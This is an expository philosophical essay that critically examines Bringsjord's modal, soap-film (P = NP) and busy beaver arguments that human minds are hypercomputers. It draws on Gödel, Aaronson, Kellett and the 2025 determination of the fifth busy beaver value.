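A computationalist could accept the stricter reading and say that a person's mind is identical to a certain program. Premise 4 would then need better support than imagination. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, anyone could imagine a mathematician finding a counterexample, but finding one was never possible.

Hypercomputers do not seem to be impossible in this way. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the usual proof shows that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem for Turing machines, but leaves open whether a different kind of machine could. There would be a contradiction only if a machine could compute its own diagonal function, which is defined to differ from every function that machines of its kind compute. So it may be logically possible for *something* to solve the halting problem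 for M₀. But premise 4 is that you and I could solve it, and that is false if our minds are programs that fail on some inputs, however easily we can picture ourselves succeeding.

Imagination can also support the opposite conclusion. Many AI researchers can easily imagine that a person's mind, say Ann's, is a certain program. In S5, a standard logic for this kind of possibility, distinct things could not have been identical. So if it is possible that Ann's mind is that program, then it is that program. The computationalist's imagined case and Bringsjord's cannot both be possible, so we need a reason other than imagination to choose between them.

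Bringsjord and Arkoudas considered the objection that their argument would also apply to a desktop computer. We normally call a computer running a program a physical Turing machine, but we can imagine it accelerating too, and the same reasoning would then prove that it is not a Turing machine. According to Syropoulos, they reply that the version of premise 4 for desktop computers is true only if those computers are actually hypercomputers. But by that standard, the original premise 4 is true only if people are actually hypercomputers. Since the argument was supposed to prove that they are, the reply answers the objection only by making the argument circular.

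Syropoulos reports another objection, that computationalism is about physical computers, not abstract ones. Premise 1 would then also have to be about physical computers, and it would be false, since a physical hypercomputer is logically possible. The reply is that computationalists say people are ordinary symbol processors, so hypercomputers are irrelevant. This describes the computationalists' view fairly, but it doesn't show that an ordinary physical processor could not possibly have been anything more, which the argument also needs.

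Acceleration also makes the word "determines" problematic. This seems to me the most serious fault in the argument, though Syropoulos doesn't mention this one either.

Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, counts the accelerating machine as a Turing machine, since only its speed changes and its rule table can stay the same. Copeland makes the same point in the title of his 1998 paper, "Even Turing machines can compute uncomputable functions". If reaching an answer after infinitely many steps counts as determining whether M₀ halts, premise 1 is false, because an accelerating Turing machine can do that. If only finitely many steps count, premise 1 is true, but the imagined person no longer supports premise 4. The argument works only if infinitely many steps count for the person but not for the machine, and Bringsjord and Arkoudas would need a separate reason for that difference.

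Other writers on hypercomputation do not put people above machines in this way. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* attributes Copeland's narrow reading of the Church-Turing thesis to the idea that machines can hypercompute and humans cannot. In *Supermachines and Superminds*, Steinhart suggests that if infinitely complex machines exist and minds are computational, some of those machines have infinitely powerful minds. A possible mind that hypercomputes could therefore be a possible machine.

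Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that no person is identical to a Turing machine. Bringsjord and Arkoudas infer hypercomputation from this by assuming that the mind, or part of it, is some kind of information processor. But a laptop is not identical to any of its programs, and it still computes nothing beyond the Turing limit. Logical possibility also doesn't establish what people can actually do, since it is logically possible for a person to jump to the Moon.

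The zbMATH reviewer of *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004) reduces the paper to three statements: no Turing machine can possibly solve the halting problem for M₀; a person possibly can, because we can imagine someone performing infinitely many steps in a finite time; and so people's computational ability exceeds that of Turing machines. The reviewer adds that it is "certainly possible for a person to find this argument less than convincing". The joke is fair, but the reviewer does not say which step fails.

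### Soap films and P versus NP

Bringsjord has used similar reasoning on whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a Turing machine can check in polynomial time. Most experts believe the two classes differ. Some problems in NP are NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time solution to any one of them would make P equal to NP.

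In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor (2004) argued that P equals NP, using the Steiner tree problem, which is to connect n points on a plane with the shortest possible network, adding junctions where they help. One version is NP-complete. To solve it physically, one puts n pins between two parallel glass plates, dips them in soap solution and lifts them out, and the film supposedly forms the shortest network. The work grows only in proportion to n. Bringsjord and Taylor then appealed to digital physics, the view that the universe is a giant computer, to infer that a physical Turing machine could do what the film does in polynomial time. If so, an abstract Turing machine could too, and P = NP.

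Real soap films do not reliably form the shortest network. A film settles into a shape that no small change would shorten, but a very different network may be shorter. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), the method works with fewer than about five points but fails with ten or more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried it on standard test problems and reported in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that he found no reason to think soap bubbles solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. He sometimes got triangular bubbles, which cannot occur in a Steiner tree.

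Bringsjord and Taylor had anticipated that the film might fail for large n. They replied that it is *physically possible* for the film not to fail, and rewrote the proof in modal logic with this as a premise. One can object that a film might succeed every time by luck, and that a Turing machine imitating it would need the same luck. NP is the class of problems that can be solved quickly with lucky guesses, so this possibility does not show that the Steiner tree problem is in P.

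They also claimed that if P and NP differ, their argument shows that hypercomputation exists in nature. This conflicts with Bringsjord's own insistence that efficiency has no bearing on what a device can compute. A Turing machine can solve the NP-complete version of the Steiner tree problem by trying every possibility, so a film that solved it quickly would not exceed the Turing limit.

In *An Argument for P = NP* (2017), Bringsjord weakened the premise again, requiring only a logically possible world whose physical laws allow the process to succeed for every n. Experiments with actual soap films are therefore irrelevant to the premise. But whether a Turing machine can solve the Steiner tree problem in polynomial time is a mathematical question, with the same answer in every possible world. If P and NP differ, no Turing machine can imitate the physics of a world with such a perfect film in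 polynomial time, and being able to imagine the film does not tell us whether P and NP differ.

The bibliography dblp lists the paper in the December 2017 issue of *Minds and Machines*, followed by a commentary and Bringsjord's reply. The critic was Arkoudas, his co-author on the modal argument for hypercomputing minds. The reply's title, *Tolerating the Barcan Formula, and Refining Digital Physics* (2017), names two points at issue. The Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, is the principle that if there could have been something with a certain property, then there is something that could have had that property. Immanuel Kant had no children but could have had one, so the formula implies that something exists that could have been his child. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. The reply cites a 1996 paper by Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta, who defend the formula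 by saying that such things exist but are not concrete.

The formula is less troubling for abstract Turing machines, since mathematicians normally assume that the same ones exist whatever the physical world is like. It allows one to infer from "there could be a Turing machine that solves the problem in polynomial time" that "there is a Turing machine that could solve it in polynomial time". But Bringsjord would still have to show that such a machine is possible, which is as hard as proving that P = NP, still an open question.

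## The busy beaver argument

Bringsjord and seven co-authors, including Kellett, published the busy beaver argument in 2006. It starts from the fact that people have found the first few values of a function that no Turing machine computes, whereas the modal argument depends on what a person could possibly do. In the abstract of the 2005 draft, *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem*, Bringsjord and his co-authors said they intended the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive". Bringsjord still cited it in 2009 as part of the abstract evidence that people hypercompute. Of all his arguments, it comes closest to meeting Rapaport's demand for a precisely defined function and a reason to believe that people can compute it.

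### The function and why no machine computes it

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, Σ(n), in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. It concerns Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, that start on a tape of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. Among those that halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most 1s, and Σ(n) is the number of 1s it leaves.

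The two-state winner is small enough to follow by hand. It writes a 1 at every step, whatever it reads. In state A, it moves right if it read a 0 and left if it read a 1, then enters state B in either case. In state B, if it read a 0, it moves left and returns to state A, and if it read a 1, it halts. Starting in state A, it halts at the sixth step with four 1s on the tape, so Σ(2) = 4.

Radó also defined S(n), the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, added the last row of this table:

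| n | Σ(n) | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 | 107 |
| 5 | 4,098 | 47,176,870 |

No Turing machine computes Σ(n) for every n. Suppose one did. We could then build a machine that uses m states to write m ones on a blank tape, doubles this number to 2m, calculates Σ(2m), leaves that many ones plus one more, and halts. Everything after writing the first m ones takes c states, whatever m is. Let m equal c. The whole machine then has 2c states and leaves Σ(2c) + 1 ones, which is more than any halting machine with 2c states can leave. So the machine we supposed cannot exist.

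### Gödel's remark about infinity

The draft's abstract presents the argument as a more precise version of Gödel's "little-known assertion" that the mind has a power "converging to infinity". Secondary sources disagree about where Gödel wrote this. A reviewer of the published paper, *A new Gödelian argument* (2006), places it in Gödel's 1951 Gibbs lecture. But Gödel presented his disjunction there, one half of which is that the human mind "infinitely surpasses" any finite machine.

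The remark about convergence comes from a note on Turing that Gödel wrote about twenty years later. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, describes two versions of the note, one from 1972 and one that the logician Hao Wang printed in a 1974 book. The 1972 version has "converge toward infinity". Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, cites the volume of Gödel's works that contains the 1972 version, but the passage he quotes has "converge to infinity", which fits Sieg's description of the version in Wang's book.

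Gödel took Turing to hold that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones because a mind has only finitely many distinguishable states. In the 1972 version of his objection, which *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) quotes at length, he replied that the mind is always developing, and that the number of its states could be finite at each stage and still grow without limit. He gave the example of set theorists forming stronger and stronger axioms of infinity, which imply that larger and larger infinite sets exist. But he wrote only that the number of states *may* grow like this, and he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure.

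Even unlimited growth would not amount to hypercomputation. Wang pointed out that the stages of the mind's development might be related in a computable way, in which case one computer could modify itself to match each stage in turn. A Turing machine can do this by writing a description of each new stage on its tape. Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of computability theory, dismissed Gödel's idea as "pie in the sky".

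### The argument

Bringsjord and his co-authors try to make the idea precise by putting a limit on the size of the machine. As *Hyperminds* explains, they measure a Turing machine's complexity by, for example, adding its number of states to its number of rules. If people are Turing machines, there should be some number k that no person's complexity exceeds. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some people have determined the first values of Σ.
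2. There is a number n such that no Turing machine of complexity k or less determines Σ(n) or any later value.
3. Anyone who can determine Σ(n) can determine Σ(n + 1), for every n.
4. Suppose that every person is a Turing machine of complexity k or less.
5. By 1 and 3, some person can determine every value of Σ.
6. By 2 and 4, that person cannot determine the values beyond a certain point. This contradicts 5, so the supposition in 4 is false.

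The authors also assume that people are information processors of some kind, and so conclude that people hypercompute.

In premise 1, Syropoulos continues the list to Σ(6), which is further than the group seems to have got. Kellett still counted 42,166 undecided six-state machines in a 2005 thesis. The argument would work just as well if the list stopped at Σ(1).

Premise 2 is true if the machine's only input is n. Suppose a machine with k states could compute Σ(n). We could add states that first write n on a blank tape. Writing n in binary takes few states. For n = 1,000,000, it takes about 20, plus a fixed number to convert between formats. If n is much larger than k, the combined machine has fewer than n states but leaves Σ(n) 1s. That is impossible, since an extra state always allows a machine to leave at least one more 1.

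A machine can therefore store the values of Σ up to roughly its own size, but not much further. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, so k for a person would presumably be in the billions at least. People have determined the values of Σ only up to n = 5, far below the limit in premise 2.

### From n to n + 1

The argument therefore depends on premise 3. Together with Σ(1) = 1, this premise implies that people can compute Σ(n) for every n, which is already the claim that they hypercompute. The argument then doesn't need k, because no Turing machine of any size can compute Σ(n) for every n. Hertel states that computationalism is false if a mind that can compute Σ(n) can eventually compute Σ(n + 1). This conditional is correct, but we need a reason to believe the "if" part without assuming that people hypercompute.

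Sceptics objected that premise 3 implies people will sooner or later solve any problem. According to Syropoulos, Bringsjord and his colleagues denied this, replying that people cannot solve the problems that even infinite-time Turing machines cannot solve. They placed the human limit just above that of ordinary Turing machines.

This answers the complaint, but it doesn't give a reason to believe premise 3, and "just above" is an understatement. For any n-state machine, a somewhat larger machine can imitate it and leave a 1 for every step. A later value of Σ is therefore an upper limit on S(n), and anyone who knows that limit can tell whether an n-state machine halts by running it for that long. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Mathematicians have been trying to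 prove the conjecture since 1742. Someone who could compute every value of Σ could in principle settle the conjecture and every other question of the same form.

In their reply, Bringsjord and his coauthors also shift the claim from individuals to humanity, which they say can always get from n to n + 1. This is more plausible, since no individual lives long enough to get very far. But humanity keeps adding people, notebooks, computers and axioms, so there is no reason to think that its complexity stays below a fixed k. Individuals also have more to work from than n. A fairly small universal Turing machine can print any number if given a long enough program, and people learn from books, colleagues and experiments. Premise 3 would still conflict with the view that this whole growing system is computable, but computationalism about individual minds doesn't require that view.

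Kellett has an argument that might support the premise directly. Let h(n) be the largest number anyone will have conceived of n thousand years from now. If people are no more powerful than Turing machines, he says, then h cannot outgrow Σ, and he finds this "very difficult to believe". But naming a number is much easier than calculating it. The expression "Σ(1,000,000) + 1" names a number larger than any of the first million values of Σ, and a computer could print names like this forever.

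### Evidence from five-state machines

Kellett's thesis also describes the group's attempt to find Σ(5). Unlike Radó's format, theirs allows each rule to write a symbol or move the head, but not both. Values are much smaller in this format, so the thesis's five-state records, which range from 11 to 16 depending on the exact rules for halting and output, aren't comparable to the 4,098 in Radó's format.

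The group's program listed the machines, left out duplicates, and looked for patterns that go on forever. One such pattern is the "Christmas tree", in which the head sweeps back and forth over a widening stretch of tape. Another is the "counter", which counts up in binary. The program settled every case up to four states, but at five it left 98 machines undecided. Kellett examined them himself, concluded that none halts, and announced that the group had "cracked" Σ(5) by means "that lie above the Turing limit".

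His reason was that a trained observer can look at a printout and be certain that a machine never halts, yet need hours or days to find a symbolic proof. He inferred that visual reasoning is separate from the manipulation of symbols, which is all a Turing machine does. But a program that recognises patterns could also classify a machine before proving anything about it, so being convinced before having a proof is not evidence of hypercomputation. Ten of the 98 were "leaning" Christmas trees, a type that the program already tested for but sometimes missed because it misidentified where the sweeps turned round. Others counted in base 3, and Kellett wrote down explicit rules for recognising them, which a program could check. These cases show that his program was incomplete, but they don't show that no program could classify the machines.

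An observer can also be certain and wrong. Blanchard and colleagues discuss Skelet #1, a five-state machine in Radó's format that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. Nobody could see that loop coming from a printout. Inspection does sometimes work. Allen Brady's 1983 proof that S(4) = 107 relied partly on "voluminous printouts" of machines that his program had not settled, and Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has since confirmed the result.

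In 2022, Tristan Stérin started the website bbchallenge.org so that volunteers could work together on the five-state case of Radó's original problem. In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a Coq proof that S(5) = 47,176,870, and the collaboration's paper also reports the proof that Σ(5) = 4,098. The Coq proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Programs called "deciders", which can each determine whether whole families of machines halt, handle all but thirteen of them. A typical decider looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine halts, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

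The five-state result gives premise 3 some support, because experts had been too pessimistic about the next step. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state values. But the proof is finite, and an ordinary computer has checked it. As with Fermat's last theorem, a program that generated every possible proof would eventually have found it, so finding Σ(5) did not require abilities beyond those of a Turing machine.

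Hertel nevertheless treats progress on Σ(5) as "new numerical evidence" for hypercomputing minds. In a January 2020 talk, he reported that he had settled 1,468,620 of the 1,676,482 five-state machines that standard methods had not decided. His program represented the tape as two whole numbers, found patterns in how they changed, and proved by induction that the patterns continued forever. He also said, correctly, that Σ(5) was most likely 4,098. But an ordinary computer found these proofs, so they are evidence of what computers can do.

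More busy beaver values would not change this, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite list of them. A thousand correct values would refute the claim that people are machines of complexity k only if k were small enough, and k is surely too large for a brain.

The next step also looks much harder than the last one. Blanchard and colleagues report that the best six-state machine known in 2025 runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before halting. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The collaboration calls some other six-state machines Cryptids because nobody knows whether they halt and the question seems to be a hard mathematical problem. Bringsjord's own university, RPI, had met a similar difficulty in its smaller format. The project's web page, *Busy Beaver*, reports that the group quickly reached an "epistemological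 'wall'" in proving that particular machines are busy beavers. These difficulties are hard to reconcile with confidence that people can always get to n + 1.

### The limits of set theory

At some point, people would also have to go beyond the usual axioms of mathematics. Aaronson writes in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that he and Adam Yedidia proved in 2016 that standard set theory, ZF, cannot determine the values of S for machines with about 7,910 or more states. Stefan O'Rear then lowered the number to 748. The proof uses a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and halts if it finds one. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could prove that this machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't do this if it is consistent.

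Blanchard and colleagues mention improvements to 636 and then 432 states, pending verification, and Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot settle even S(20). These bounds are for S, but ZF must also fail to settle Σ(n) from some larger n onwards, since the value of Σ(n) for any such n would give an upper bound on S(748).

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the logician Harvey Friedman explained that this means ZF cannot prove, for any n from the bound onwards, that the value is m for any number m. He also showed that ZF can prove the value for n if and only if, for each non-halting machine with up to n states, it can prove that the machine never halts. So to determine values that ZF cannot prove, people would have to establish that certain machines never halt where ZF cannot.

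They could do this by adopting stronger axioms, as Gödel suggested. But a computer can add axioms too. To outdo every computer, people would need a reliable way of always choosing axioms that are both true and strong enough, and no one has described one. Turing made a similar point in 1950, as Sieg recounts. A person might be cleverer than any given machine, but another machine might then be cleverer than that person, and nobody triumphs over all machines at once. According to premise 3, people will never get stuck. The independence results don't disprove this, but five successes, all well short of these bounds, are very weak evidence for it.
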